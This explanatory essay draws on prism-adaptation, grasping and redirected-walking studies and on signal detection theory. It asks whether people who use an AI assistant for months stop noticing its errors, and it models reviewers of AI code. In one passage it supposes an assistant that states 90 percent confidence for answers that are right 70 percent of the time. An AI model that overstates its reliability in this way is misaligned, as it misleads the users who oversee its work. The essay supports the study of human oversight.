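# Noticing an AI assistant's errors after adapting to it

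## How people adapt to a tool that distorts

Suppose someone has used an AI assistant all day at work for six months, and the assistant drops the last row whenever it copies a long table. The user noticed this every time in the first week but no longer notices it.

That could mean either that the user adds the missing row back out of habit, so the finished tables are correct, or that the rows just go missing. In the first case the user has adapted to the assistant, here meaning that their behaviour or perception has changed in a way that reduces the errors a tool causes. In the second case the user has only got used to it. An outside observer couldn't tell the two cases apart, because the user has stopped complaining in both.

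Researchers have barely begun to measure how months of using a chatbot affect people. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) list over-reliance and a gradual loss of skill among the effects that grow, or only appear, with continued use. They also note that most safety research on language models examines risks visible at a single moment. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have studied how people adapt to distorting tools, mostly using glasses, which are much simpler than a chatbot. Pointing at a lamp while wearing them is very different from checking a chatbot's work, so the findings may not carry over. But the experimenter knows exactly how much the glasses distort and can measure how much of the distortion the wearer has corrected.

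### Prism glasses

Glasses made of wedge-shaped prisms bend light, shifting everything the wearer sees to one side. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* (Petitet, O'Reilly and O'Shea, 2018) describes the usual experiment. A person first points at targets without the glasses to give a baseline. They then put on glasses that shift the view by, say, 10 degrees to the right. When they point at a lamp straight ahead, they land to the right of it. They see the miss, and their next attempt lands a little closer. After some tens of attempts, they hit the lamp or come close.

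When the person takes the glasses off, they can see normally, but they miss to the left when they point. This is the aftereffect, a change in behaviour that remains after the distortion has gone, and it wears off with more pointing. It is the best evidence that something in the person has changed, because someone who had been aiming to the left on purpose would stop once the glasses were off.

*Limited Plasticity of Prismatic Visuomotor Adaptation* (Spang, Wischhusen and Fahle, 2017) reports a version of the experiment with prisms that shifted the view by about 16 degrees. Twenty people sat at an opaque table and pointed underneath it at a mark on the far edge, so they saw their fingertip only at the end of each movement. They made 120 movements without prisms, 120 with them and 120 more without. The first movement with prisms missed by 10.5 degrees on average. By the end of that phase the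 error had levelled off at around 0.2 degrees, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The first movement after the prisms came off missed by 7.8 degrees in the opposite direction.

Other participants threw soft balls at a blue spot two metres away, on a wall covered in Velcro, so each ball stuck where it landed. Their first throws with the prisms on missed by 13 or 14 degrees, and their first throws after taking them off missed by 10 or 11 degrees in the opposite direction. Although some of them threw 240 times with the prisms on, their error levelled off at about 0.8 degrees, or 2.8 centimetres on the wall. A miss of that size is visible, but Spang and colleagues suspect that the normal scatter of throws hides the bias. Throws without prisms vary by about 2 degrees, and a person who averages over only the last few throws can't distinguish a small steady bias from chance, so nothing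 prompts them to correct further.

The prisms shifted the view by 16 degrees, but the first pointing error was only 10.5 degrees. Pochopien, Spang and colleagues (2017), in *On the Mechanics of Immediate Corrections and Aftereffects in Prism Adaptation*, traced this gap to head movement. In a lit room, people unknowingly turn their heads slightly towards the shift when they put the prisms on. In the dark, where they hardly turn at all, the first error was more than 80 percent of the prisms' shift, compared with a little over 70 percent in the light. So people have partly corrected for the prisms before they make an error or notice one.

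### Deliberate and automatic correction

Petitet and colleagues borrow an analogy from the older literature. A marksman's rifle has a misaligned telescopic sight, so every shot lands 10 degrees to the right. He can hit the target either by aiming 10 degrees to the left or by realigning the sight. Aiming to the left corresponds to explicit adaptation, in which the person knows about the distortion and compensates on purpose. Explicit adaptation is quick, and the person can drop it at will. Realigning the sight corresponds to implicit adaptation, which is automatic and usually slower, and which produces most of the aftereffect.

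People can adapt automatically, even to feedback they know is false. In *Automatic, But Not Autonomous* (Liddy, O'Bryan and colleagues, 2026), participants reached for a target while an on-screen cursor moved at a fixed 45 degrees to one side, wherever the hand went. The experimenters told them that they had no control over the cursor's direction and should ignore it, but their hands still drifted away from the cursor. In the group that only reached, the drift had grown to nearly 11 degrees by the end of 160 reaches, and about 8 degrees remained when the cursor disappeared.

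People don't reliably notice the change either. In *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence* (Evans, Taylor and Landy, 2025), 20 people reached with a similar false cursor, which swung slowly from side to side, and were asked after each reach how confident they were. Everyone's hand followed the swings in the opposite direction, but confidence changed with the swings in only about half of the participants.

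People can also fail to notice a distortion that arrives gradually. Gaveau, Prablanc and colleagues (2014), in *Visuomotor adaptation needs a validation of prediction error by feedback error*, raised the strength of the prisms in six small steps, up to 14 degrees. Each step moved the target by about two centimetres, close to the natural scatter of people's pointing, so the participants blamed the misses on their own clumsiness. When the prisms went back to neutral, they missed by almost five centimetres on average, a third of the full shift. This happened only when they had seen hand and target together at the end of each movement. In another condition, they made 60 movements while seeing their hand, displaced by the same prisms, against a black background with no target. They showed no aftereffect, because with nothing to compare the hand to, they had made no lasting correction.

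What people blame for an error also affects how they adapt to it. In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) rotated a cursor half a degree further on each trial, up to 70 degrees. Occasionally they hid the cursor and asked people to reach straight for the target. Uninstructed people were off by 10 to 14 degrees on those reaches. The experimenters warned a second group about the rotation in advance, and told a third only that people's movements tend to drift when they can't see their hand. All three groups coped with the same distortion about equally well. But when the cursor was hidden, people who expected outside interference were off by about 6 degrees less than the uninstructed group, and people who expected a flaw in themselves were off by about 9 degrees more.

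Wang and colleagues delayed the cursor by a second and a half, which almost eliminates the familiar kind of automatic recalibration. They therefore conclude that there is a second automatic process, which they call implicit aiming. This suggests that a simple split between explicit and implicit adaptation is probably too neat. An AI user who blames every poor answer on a badly worded question may well be in the same position as the third group, but these participants were only judging where a cursor was.

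### The correction, trial by trial

A short model captures most of this. Call the distortion p and the correction the person has learned so far x, both in degrees. The error the person sees is whatever the correction doesn't cover:

e = p − x

This is the error signal, the difference between what the person expected and what they observed. After each attempt the correction changes:

x′ = A·x + b·e

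Here x′ is the correction on the next attempt. Retention, A, is the share of the existing correction that carries over to the next attempt. Error sensitivity, b, is the fraction of the error that the person corrects on the next attempt. Error sensitivity does not measure conscious noticing, and the false-cursor experiments show that it can be above zero in someone who is trying to ignore the error.

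Suppose a person wears glasses that shift the view by 10 degrees, with A = 0.95 and b = 0.2. The first error is the full 10 degrees because the person has not yet made any correction. The person then corrects a fifth of that error, so x becomes 2 and the second error is 8. On the third attempt, x is 0.95 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.5, and the error is 6.5.

| Attempt | Distortion p | Learned correction x | Visible error e |
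|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| After many | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Glasses off | 0 | 8 | −8 |

The error stops shrinking at 2 degrees because the person then forgets as much on each attempt as they learn. They forget 5 percent of an 8-degree correction, which is 0.4 degrees, and learn 20 percent of a 2-degree error, which is also 0.4. In general the error settles at p(1 − A)/(1 − A + b), and it would reach zero only if the person forgot nothing. When the glasses come off, p drops to zero while x is still 8, so the person misses by 8 degrees the other way. If they can see these misses, the error shrinks to 6 and then 4.5. If they can't, the correction fades only through forgetting and takes about 14 attempts to halve.

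van der Kooij, Brenner and colleagues (2015), in *Visuomotor Adaptation*, tested the idea of a balance directly. Thirteen people moved a hand-held cube to targets in a virtual display that rotated the feedback by 10 degrees, and their correction levelled off at 79 percent, leaving about 2 degrees. The experimenters then changed the size of the errors on display. When they doubled every visible error, the correction rose to 90 percent. When they halved it, the correction stopped at about 67 percent.

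In the model, doubling or halving the visible error has the same effect as doubling or halving b, and the worked example gives plateaus of 89 and 67 percent. The match is close, but it shouldn't be given too much weight, because the ratio of forgetting to learning alone fixes all three plateaus. To fit the whole course of the data, van der Kooij and colleagues needed two simultaneous processes, a fast one that corrected 46 percent of each error and forgot 23 percent of what it had learned, and a slow one that corrected 3 percent and forgot 1 percent. Liddy and colleagues, whose method isolates automatic correction, found an error sensitivity of only about 0.02 per round of four reaches. The value of 0.2 is therefore convenient for an example but not universal, and b can also change with the errors a person has met before.

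The magnification result bears on the throwers who never got back to normal. If people stop correcting because a small bias is lost in the scatter, magnifying the display shouldn't help, because it magnifies the scatter by the same factor. But it did help, which favours forgetting as the explanation, at least for moving a cube around. Throwing may be different, and forgetting and scatter could both play a part.

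In that study, some participants remarked without being asked that the feedback was off when errors were shown at normal or double size. None of the 13 did when errors were shown at half size, even though they left the most distortion uncorrected in that condition. This is only a hint, because the experimenters weren't testing detection and a person may notice something without mentioning it.

In the model, an error signal can fade while its cause remains. At the plateau, the wearer sees an error of 2 degrees, although the glasses still shift the view by 10. A wearer who judged the glasses by recent misses would think they were nearly harmless. Steady accuracy is also a poor guide to how firmly the correction has set in. Petitet and colleagues describe experiments in which pointing under prisms soon stopped improving, but the aftereffect became more stable the longer people continued.

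The user who puts the missing row back is in much the same situation. The finished tables are correct, so they don't show the fault. The fault becomes apparent if the developer repairs the assistant and the last row starts appearing twice, or if a colleague who never learned to restore the row takes over.

None of this shows that the wearer has become worse at noticing errors, because a 2-degree error is harder for anybody to see than a 10-degree one. It takes a different kind of experiment to test whether adaptation reduces conscious detection of an error of the same size, and some work on mismatched sizes suggests that it does.

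### A reviewer who flags less

Measuring detection by how often a person says "this is wrong" mixes up two things. Discrimination is how well the person tells errors from correct cases, and the criterion is how readily they say "error" at all. The distinction comes from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed as a framework for people who supervise AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

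A hypothetical reviewer checks 100 code changes from an AI assistant every month. In January, 20 of the changes are faulty. She flags 16 of those and 8 of the 80 sound ones, for a total of 24. In June she flags only 13 changes. Her manager can't tell from the count alone whether that is good news.

| | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Total flags | Discrimination d′ | Criterion c |
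|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 24 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| June, if she needs more evidence before flagging | 11 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 13 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| June, if she also tells them apart less well | 7 of 20 | 6 of 80 | 13 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| June, if the assistant has improved | 4 of 5 | 9 of 95 | 13 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The last two columns use the standard formulas given in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026). H is the hit rate, the share of faulty changes that she flags, and F is the false alarm rate, the share of sound changes that she flags. The formulas are d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)], where Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that she is better at telling faulty changes from sound ones. A higher c means that she is more reluctant to flag a change. The catch rate, the share of the assistant's errors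 that she identifies, is 80 percent in January and could be 55, 35 or 80 percent in June with the same 13 flags.

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in the first seven months of 2025, with 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.5 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6 percent in the second. Among people with at least 20 reviews, it rose from about 28 percent in the earliest tenth of their reviews to about 43 percent in the latest. Yu and colleagues read this as habituation. They may be right, but nobody knows how many of the approved changes were faulty. The agents may have improved over those months, or the reviewers may have learned to give them easier jobs. About 28 percent of the reviewers became less approving. If reviewers had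 stopped reading carefully, their written comments might also have become shorter or vaguer, but on average they didn't.

Benk and Miller ran an experiment with known right answers, which made it possible to separate discrimination from the criterion. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone and others got help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor discrimination differed reliably between the groups. But people who received the AI's recommendation had a lower criterion, meaning they needed less evidence before they said that the theme was there. Those who got a recommendation with no chance to explore alternatives lowered their criterion further between the first ten trials and the last ten. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their criterion was no different.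 Benk and Miller take this to mean that expertise gives no protection, which is a strong conclusion to draw from online panel volunteers solving word puzzles. The basic result still matters, because anyone who measured only accuracy would have missed the change in criterion.

A shift in criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who lean towards accepting the AI's advice do better when the AI is more accurate than they are and worse when it is less accurate. Problems arise when people misjudge the AI's accuracy.

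That is miscalibration, a mismatch between how reliable an assistant seems, or says it is, and how often it is right. An assistant that attaches "90 percent sure" to answers that turn out correct 70 percent of the time is miscalibrated, and so is the trust of a user who relies on that figure. Missed errors can make the problem worse. In the worst version of June, the reviewer finds 7 real faults in 100 changes. If she judges the assistant by what she finds, she'll think it is correct 93 percent of the time, when it is actually correct 80 percent of the time. She then has a reason to check less, and if she does, she'll find even fewer faults.

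### Three ways of missing an error

Suppose the user from the beginning misses an error and sends off a table without its last row. This can happen in three ways, and the cases in later sections fit them fairly well.

- **Not perceiving.** The user reads the table to the end and the gap doesn't register. The evidence was in front of them and they were paying attention to it.
- **Not looking.** The user never reads the table, or skims the top few lines, because the last fifty were fine or because there is no time.
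- **Lacking the skill.** The user reads the table with care and has no idea that a row is missing, because they no longer know, or never knew, what the table ought to contain.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a related scheme for designing oversight. They argue that monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. The second condition covers failures of both perception and attention, and the third covers much of what skill does. The first is a useful addition because, if the assistant shows only a summary of the table, the user can't find the missing row however carefully or skilfully they look, and it would be unfair to count that against them.

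Prism adaptation bears most directly on failing to perceive an error, because the wearer is looking straight at the target and can point as well as ever. It is less relevant to someone who never opens the file. Long use of an assistant could plausibly cause people to stop looking for errors, stop perceiving them, or stop being able to recognise them. These failures need different remedies. Making an error stand out more doesn't help a person who isn't looking, and extra time doesn't help one who can't recognise the fault.

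A catch rate alone can't show whether a person misses errors because they didn't look, have lost the skill, or no longer perceive the errors. Records of what the person opened, and for how long, can show whether they looked. A test with the AI switched off can show whether they still have the skill. If they looked and have the skill, the cause is probably perception. Discrimination (d′) and criterion can't separate these causes on their own, because d′ will be lower both for a reviewer who approves half the changes unread and for one who has forgotten how to read the code. One cause can also lead to another over time, since a person who seldom looks gets little practice and may lose the skill.

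## Noticing a size mismatch after the hand has adapted

A person who has adapted to prism glasses can accurately reach for the lamp, so they have little left to notice. To test whether adapting itself makes people worse at noticing, an experimenter needs a distortion that people can still perceive however well they adapt, and must ask them about it repeatedly. Müller, Bendixen and Kopiske (2024) did this with aluminium blocks and a mirror in *Sensorimotor adaptation impedes perturbation detection in grasping*.

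### Seeing one block and feeling another

Each participant looked into a mirror and saw a block 40, 44 or 48 mm long. A second block stood behind the mirror, exactly where the reflected one appeared to be. The participant couldn't see this hidden block or their own hand. They reached behind the mirror, gripped the hidden block between thumb and index finger, and pressed a button to say whether it felt larger or smaller than the block they saw, with no option to answer "the same".

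When people reach for an object, they open their fingers slightly wider than the object looks and then close them. If the hidden block is longer than the visible one, the fingers meet it sooner than expected, and the person opens them wider on later grasps. Müller and colleagues tracked the fingers and fitted the correction model from the previous section to the widest opening in each grasp. The error signal is the difference between the opening the person used and the opening that suited the block they felt. This error shrinks as the hand adapts, but the size mismatch does not. Someone whose grip has adapted perfectly still sees a 40 mm block and feels a 52 mm one.

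The experiment used two schedules. Under the constant schedule, the two blocks matched for four grasps. Then the hidden block suddenly became 3, 6 or 12 mm longer or shorter than the visible one and stayed so for 16 grasps before the blocks matched again. Under the changing schedule, the mismatch rose and fell in a wave over 36 grasps. When the peak was 12 mm, the hidden block was too long by about 6, 10.5, 12, 10.5 and 6 mm on successive grasps. The blocks then matched for one grasp, and then the hidden block was too short by the same amounts.

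A hand can catch up with a constant mismatch, but it always lags behind a changing one. If noticing a mismatch depends only on its size, people should answer equally well at the beginning and end of a constant run. If the error signal also helps, their answers should get worse over a constant run and stay about the same over a changing one.

### Accuracy fell when the mismatch stayed the same

Among the 48 people in the main experiment, accuracy under the constant schedule fell by about 0.8 percentage points per grasp. If the decline was linear, accuracy dropped by about 12 points between the first and last of the 16 mismatched grasps. Under the changing schedule, accuracy barely changed, rising by 0.03 points per grasp. In an earlier pilot with 23 people, accuracy similarly fell by 0.5 points per grasp under the constant schedule and rose by 0.07 under the changing one.

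People initially did equally well under both schedules. The table shows how often they were right in the main experiment, both on the first grasp after a sudden mismatch, before the hand had adapted, and at the peaks of a changing mismatch. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Size of mismatch | First grasp, constant schedule | Peak, changing schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 76.0% | 75.2% |
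| 6 mm | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| 12 mm | 99.0% | 99.5% |

Müller and colleagues also calculated each person's just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference that the person can reliably tell. To find it, researchers plot how often someone answers "larger" against the true mismatch and fit an S-shaped curve. A steep curve means a small just-noticeable difference. One common definition is half the distance between the point where people give one of the two answers 25 percent of the time and the point where they give it 75 percent of the time. *Perceptual sensitivity supports online control, while perceptual prediction errors drive motor memory* (Gonzalez-Rubio, Costello and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for walking. In Müller and colleagues' main experiment, the just-noticeable difference averaged 6.0 mm under the constant schedule and 4.2 mm under the changing one. In the pilot, it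 averaged 4.4 and 3.4 mm.

These people had to compare the two sizes on every grasp, so they were still looking for the mismatch when they missed it. Of the three ways of missing an error, this was a failure to perceive it. But the task differs from noticing unprompted that something is wrong, because the participants knew that the sizes might differ and only had to say in which direction.

### Whether adaptation caused the fall

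Besides how far the hand could adapt, the schedules differed in how long the right answer stayed the same, which was 16 grasps in a row under the constant schedule and only five under the changing one. People who have given the same answer many times may start to switch, and Müller and colleagues concede that they can't cleanly separate this tendency from a real loss of perception. They can rule out tiredness, because the changing runs were longer and accuracy held up. The fall in accuracy under the constant schedule was also not reliably smaller for the 12 mm mismatch, which almost everyone judged correctly at first. People who can plainly feel the answer have little reason to switch, so this result counts somewhat against the tendency to switch as the whole explanation.

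Better evidence comes from virtual reality. In a technique called redirected walking, the headset slowly turns the scene while the user walks, so that a person who believes they are walking straight follows a curve. In *Shrinking Circles*, Bölling, Stein and colleagues (2019) had 12 people walk back and forth for about 20 minutes while the headset always bent their path to the right, along a circle with a radius of 9.6 metres. Before and after this exposure, the participants walked paths with seven different curvatures, including leftward ones, in random order, and said which way each path had bent. After the exposure, the curve had to be stronger for them to notice it. Repetition can't explain this result, because the right answer varied from walk to walk.

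The effect may not last, though. Hypki, Anvari and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Adaptation in VR*, exposed ten people to the same curve in nine sessions over two weeks. At the start of most later sessions, participants trying to walk straight with nothing to guide them veered about a metre to the right over less than six metres. Their movements had stayed adapted overnight, and even over a weekend. But their detection thresholds, measured at least a day after the last exposure, hadn't changed reliably.

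The threshold test included curves of many strengths in both directions, and whenever people had just taken it, most of their veer was gone. Hypki and colleagues suspect that the varied curves undid the adaptation. If so, the result doesn't show how well these people would have noticed the familiar curve if they had kept walking it.

### Dulled senses or a new idea of normal

Even if adaptation does cause people to miss a constant mismatch, Müller and colleagues' data fit two explanations of how. They favour a shrinking error signal. As the grip improves, the fingers no longer touch the block at an odd moment or with an odd force, so the person loses a clue to the mismatch. The other explanation is sensory attenuation, in which the brain dampens sensations it has predicted. With practice, people predict more precisely what each grasp will feel like, so they may feel the block's size more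 faintly.

Walking experiments suggest a third possibility. Gonzalez-Rubio and colleagues had 14 people walk for about an hour on a treadmill with a separate belt for each leg, one running 500 mm per second faster than the other. At intervals, the experimenters varied the difference in speed and asked which leg felt slower. At first, the legs felt equal when the belts ran at the same speed. By the end, they felt equal when one belt was 291 mm per second faster, so about 58 percent of the imposed difference felt normal. The just-noticeable difference hadn't reliably changed, which means people could still tell speeds apart about as finely as before.

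The same kind of shift could explain the grasping result. Suppose half of any constant mismatch came to feel normal. A 6 mm mismatch would then feel like 3 mm, and according to the table above, accuracy would drop from 87.5 to 76 percent. A 12 mm mismatch would feel like 6 mm, and accuracy would drop from 99 to 87.5 percent. Both drops are 11.5 points, close to the 12 points participants lost over 16 grasps.

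A shift in what feels equal would also enlarge the just-noticeable difference, even if people judged size as precisely as before. Müller and colleagues fitted one curve per person to all the runs under a schedule. If the point that felt equal moved one way when the hidden block was too long and the other way when it was too short, the combined curve would be flatter. This is only a rough calculation, and the experiment didn't test it. The matching grasps at the end of each run might have helped test it, because two equal blocks should have felt unequal after a shift. But the analysis of accuracy left those grasps out because neither of the two answers was correct.

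The two accounts suggest different remedies. Someone whose sense of normal has shifted can still detect differences. If the user from the previous section has come to regard tables without a last row as normal, they might still notice at once when a column goes missing. They could probably also see the original problem again if they had an undistorted example to compare. Someone whose senses have dulled would gain less from such an example.

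### People who corrected more did not notice less

Müller and colleagues didn't find that the people who adapted most strongly lost the most accuracy, which one would expect if adapting makes a mismatch harder to notice. The correlation between a person's error sensitivity and their change in accuracy under the constant schedule was −0.12 in the main experiment and −0.07 in the pilot. Error sensitivity wasn't reliably related to the just-noticeable difference either.

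This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Müller and colleagues point out that adapting might make people notice less, while noticing might help them correct on purpose, and the two effects could cancel out. The grip was also a rather poor measure in the main experiment. For each extra millimetre in the visible block, people opened their fingers only 0.32 mm wider, compared with 0.93 mm in the pilot. A noisy measure can hide a real correlation, and the statistical tests supported neither a relationship nor its absence.

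Müller and colleagues suggest that future work measure pupil size, which doesn't depend on people's answers. *Pupil diameter tracked during motor adaptation in humans* (Yokoi and Weiler, 2022) reports an experiment in which a force suddenly began to disturb people's reaching movements. Their pupils widened sharply on the first disturbed reach, but 95 reaches later this reaction was back to its normal level. That fits a fading error signal, and nobody had to press the same button repeatedly. However, a person's pupils can stop reacting to something the person still knows is there.

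### Gradual onset did not hide the mismatch

Researchers often introduce a distortion gradually so that people won't notice it. In the grasping experiment, however, people judged a mismatch about as well at the peak of a wave as when it appeared all at once, as the table shows. A gradual start therefore isn't enough to hide a mismatch. In this experiment, people were less accurate only when the mismatch stayed the same after a gradual start.

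However, the wave wasn't very gradual. It went from zero to 12 mm in three grasps, and the first step was 6 mm, more than the average just-noticeable difference under that schedule. Gaveau and colleagues used prism steps small enough for their effects to pass for clumsiness. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of steps probably affects how well a change is masked.

Whether people notice a change also depends on whether they expect one. In 1997, Kagerer, Contreras-Vidal and Stelmach rotated what people saw of their movements in 10-degree steps, up to 90 degrees, and reported that nobody noticed. Gaffin-Cahn, Hudson and Landy (2019), in *Did I do that?*, find it hard to believe that anyone could be completely unaware of a 90-degree rotation. They think it more likely that a gradual build-up raises the detection threshold somewhat, and they stress that the people in the 1997 experiment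 had no reason to look out for a change. The people grasping blocks had to answer a question about it every time.

### How large a distortion people can report

Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues wanted to know how large a distortion must be for people to report it when they have adapted as little as possible. Five people, one of them an author, each made about 4,000 reaches towards targets on a table. After each reach, a dot on a screen showed where the finger had landed, and the participants said whether the dot was in the wrong place. On half of the reaches, the experimenters displaced the dot by varying amounts in one of two opposite directions. They randomised the order so that no lasting correction could build up.

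Participants could reliably report a displacement once it was about 1.5 times the normal scatter of their own reaches. "Reliably" here means a d′ of 1, or about 69 percent correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. Displacement relative to each person's scatter predicted the answers better than displacement in millimetres. A steady-handed person can therefore spot a smaller displacement than a clumsy one, presumably because the clumsy person is used to seeing misses of that size.

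The participants judged mostly by how far the dot landed from the target and made little use of where they felt their finger to be. If a displacement to the right canceled a miss to the left, the dot landed on the target and they tended to say that nothing was wrong. This happened by chance in the experiment, but an adapted person cancels most of the distortion on every attempt. If they judged in the same way, they would have little to report. Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues didn't test this, since their random displacements were meant to prevent adaptation.

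### Correcting without noticing

In *Dissociating the behavioral and computational features of implicit motor learning*, Kim, Darley and colleagues (2026) measured correction and detection in the same 16 people on separate days. In the correction session, the cursor's path was rotated by up to 10 degrees to either side on some reaches, with an undistorted reach before and after each one. The change in direction between the two undistorted reaches measured the correction. After a rotation of 1 degree, people shifted their next reach by about half a degree in the opposite direction. They made almost no correction for their own random misses, which suggests that their movement system could distinguish its own errors from those the experimenter introduced.

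In the detection session, the experimenters rotated the cursor on half of 800 reaches. After each reach, people said whether they had noticed a rotation and were then told whether they were right. Even with this feedback, they needed a rotation of about 3.6 degrees to reach a d′ of 1. People who corrected more strongly were no better at detecting rotations, and differences in one ability accounted for only 3 percent of the differences in the other.

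The contrast between 1 degree and 3.6 degrees is less striking than it sounds, because the half-degree correction is an average over many reaches, while the 3.6-degree threshold describes how well people did on single answers. Single reaches scattered by about 2 degrees, so nobody could have told from one reach whether a person had responded to a 1-degree rotation. Over enough trials, people's answers about 1-degree rotations might also have turned out slightly better than chance.

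The lack of a relationship between the two abilities is more informative, although 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate one. Kim and colleagues also found that a simple comparison between the seen cursor and the felt hand best described people's corrections, while their reports best fitted a model in which people also considered how likely a rotation was and how large it tended to be. Correcting an error and reporting it therefore seem to involve different calculations, even when they start from much the same information. The experiment doesn't show that correcting makes people notice less, because the rotations kept changing and people couldn't get used to any of them.

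### What noticing changes

Kloss and Kunde (2026), in *Agents’ awareness of visuo-motor incongruency determines changes in haptic sensitivity*, compared how people behaved when they noticed a distortion and when they missed it. Participants drew circles with a pen while a dot on a screen copied the movement of their hidden hand. Partway through most trials, the dot began to move 20 to 72.5 percent further than the pen, so participants had to draw smaller circles to keep it on the same path. They pressed a key if they noticed the change. In half of the trials, they also received a faint vibration on the drawing hand near the end, and said afterwards whether they had felt it.

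People drew smaller circles even in trials where they reported no change. This is clearer evidence than the 1-degree result that people correct without noticing, because the correction and the failure to report a change occurred in the same trials. When people did notice the change, they drew slightly smaller circles than when they didn't.

People's hands were also more sensitive when they noticed the change. In the first experiment, with 49 people, d′ for the vibration averaged 1.43 when they noticed the change and 1.14 when they missed it. In the second, with 34 people who had to keep the dot within a marked track, the averages were 1.64 and 1.32. The criterion didn't change reliably in either experiment, so people weren't just more willing to say they had felt something. When they missed a change, their sensitivity was about the same as in trials without one.

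Kloss and Kunde think that people who notice a mismatch start paying more attention to their hand. But people may instead notice the mismatch because they happen to be paying more attention to their hand at that moment. The researchers tested whether feeling the vibration in one trial made people better at noticing the change in the next, and it didn't. This was a weak test because there were few trials without a change. They also had to exclude nearly half of the participants in the first experiment and more than half in the second, mostly because those people felt the vibration almost always or almost never. If their interpretation is right, people who notice a distortion start collecting more information about it, while people who correct for it without noticing do not.

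## How past errors change the response to the next one

In the worked example with the prism glasses, the wearer corrected a fifth of every error, whether it was the first or the fiftieth. Real people's error sensitivity may depend on the errors they have already made. In experiments it has fallen, risen or stayed the same, depending on which errors people met before. Because sensitivity doesn't always fall the longer someone uses a distorting tool, such a decline may not explain why people stop reacting to familiar faults.

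### Measuring the next correction

Rearranging the model from the first section gives the error sensitivity on a single attempt:

b = (x′ − A·x) / e

Suppose a person is correcting by 3 degrees, misses by 5 degrees, and corrects by 4 degrees on the next attempt. If A is 0.95, they would have kept 2.85 degrees of correction without the error. The error therefore added 1.15 degrees, and b is 1.15 / 5 = 0.23. Avraham, Keizman and Shmuelof (2020), in *Environmental consistency modulation of error sensitivity during motor adaptation is explicitly controlled*, calculate b this way for people steering a rotated cursor.

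To measure what a person learns from a single error, researchers have them make three reaches with a robot arm. On the first and third, the robot keeps the hand in a straight channel between stiff virtual walls, so the person can't miss, and a sensor records how hard they push sideways against the wall. On the second, the robot pushes the hand off course. If the person pushes back harder on the third reach than on the first, the difference is what they learned from the error on the second.

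Neither method involves asking people what they noticed, and researchers can even measure error sensitivity in monkeys. In *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, the monkeys' error sensitivity fell by 22 percent on average when the experimenters blocked signals leaving the cerebellum, a part of the brain that automatic correction depends on.

Error sensitivity can also rise when people have less attention to spare. In the false-cursor experiment by Liddy and colleagues, people who did a second task while reaching corrected a larger share of each error than people who only reached. The busier people probably weren't noticing more, so a fall in someone's error sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean they have stopped seeing the error.

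### A memory of errors

It makes sense to learn a lot from an error if its cause will still be there next time. If the cause is about to reverse, correcting for it makes the next attempt worse. Herzfeld, Vaswani and colleagues (2014), in *A Memory of Errors in Sensorimotor Learning*, proposed that the brain keeps track of this by comparing each error with the one that follows. If both go in the same direction, sensitivity to errors like the first one rises. If they go in opposite directions, it falls:

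new b(e₁) = old b(e₁) + β · sign(e₁ · e₂)

Here e₁ is the earlier error and e₂ the later one. The sign is +1 if they point the same way and −1 if they don't, and β is the size of the step. The full model also spreads the change to errors of similar size. It builds sensitivity out of overlapping bell curves, each with its peak at a different error cᵢ and with its own weight wᵢ:

b(e) = Σ wᵢ · gᵢ(e), where gᵢ(e) = exp(−(e − cᵢ)² / 2σ²)

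new w = old w + β · sign(e₁ · e₂) · g(e₁) / (g(e₁)ᵀg(e₁))

The last fraction scales the update so that sensitivity to e₁ changes by β, as in the short version. Sensitivity to other errors changes less the further they are from e₁, and σ sets how far the change spreads.

Suppose an experimenter holds every error at 4 degrees, sensitivity starts at 0.2, and β is 0.02. One person's errors all go to the right, while another's alternate between right and left, starting on the right. Assume the two sides are too far apart for a change on one to affect the other.

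| Error number | Sensitivity, all to the right | Correction | Sensitivity, alternating | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80° | 0.20 | 0.80° |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80° | 0.20 | 0.80° |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.88° | 0.18 | 0.72° |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.96° | 0.18 | 0.72° |
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.04° | 0.16 | 0.64° |
| 6 | 0.28 | 1.12° | 0.16 | 0.64° |
| 7 | 0.30 | 1.20° | 0.14 | 0.56° |

The seventh error is 4 degrees to the right for both people, but the first person corrects more than twice as much of it. Sensitivity falls more slowly in the alternating run than it rises in the other run, because each comparison affects only one side.

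To test the idea, Herzfeld and colleagues had 27 people reach for targets while a robot pushed their hand to one side or the other. The push rarely changed direction for nine people, changed fairly often for another nine, and changed very often for the rest. The pushes averaged out to zero over each block of 30 reaches, so people had no overall bias to learn. In the first block, all three groups learned about the same amount from a probe. Later, people whose pushes rarely changed direction learned more from probe errors of the same size than they had at the start, and people whose pushes changed very often learned less.

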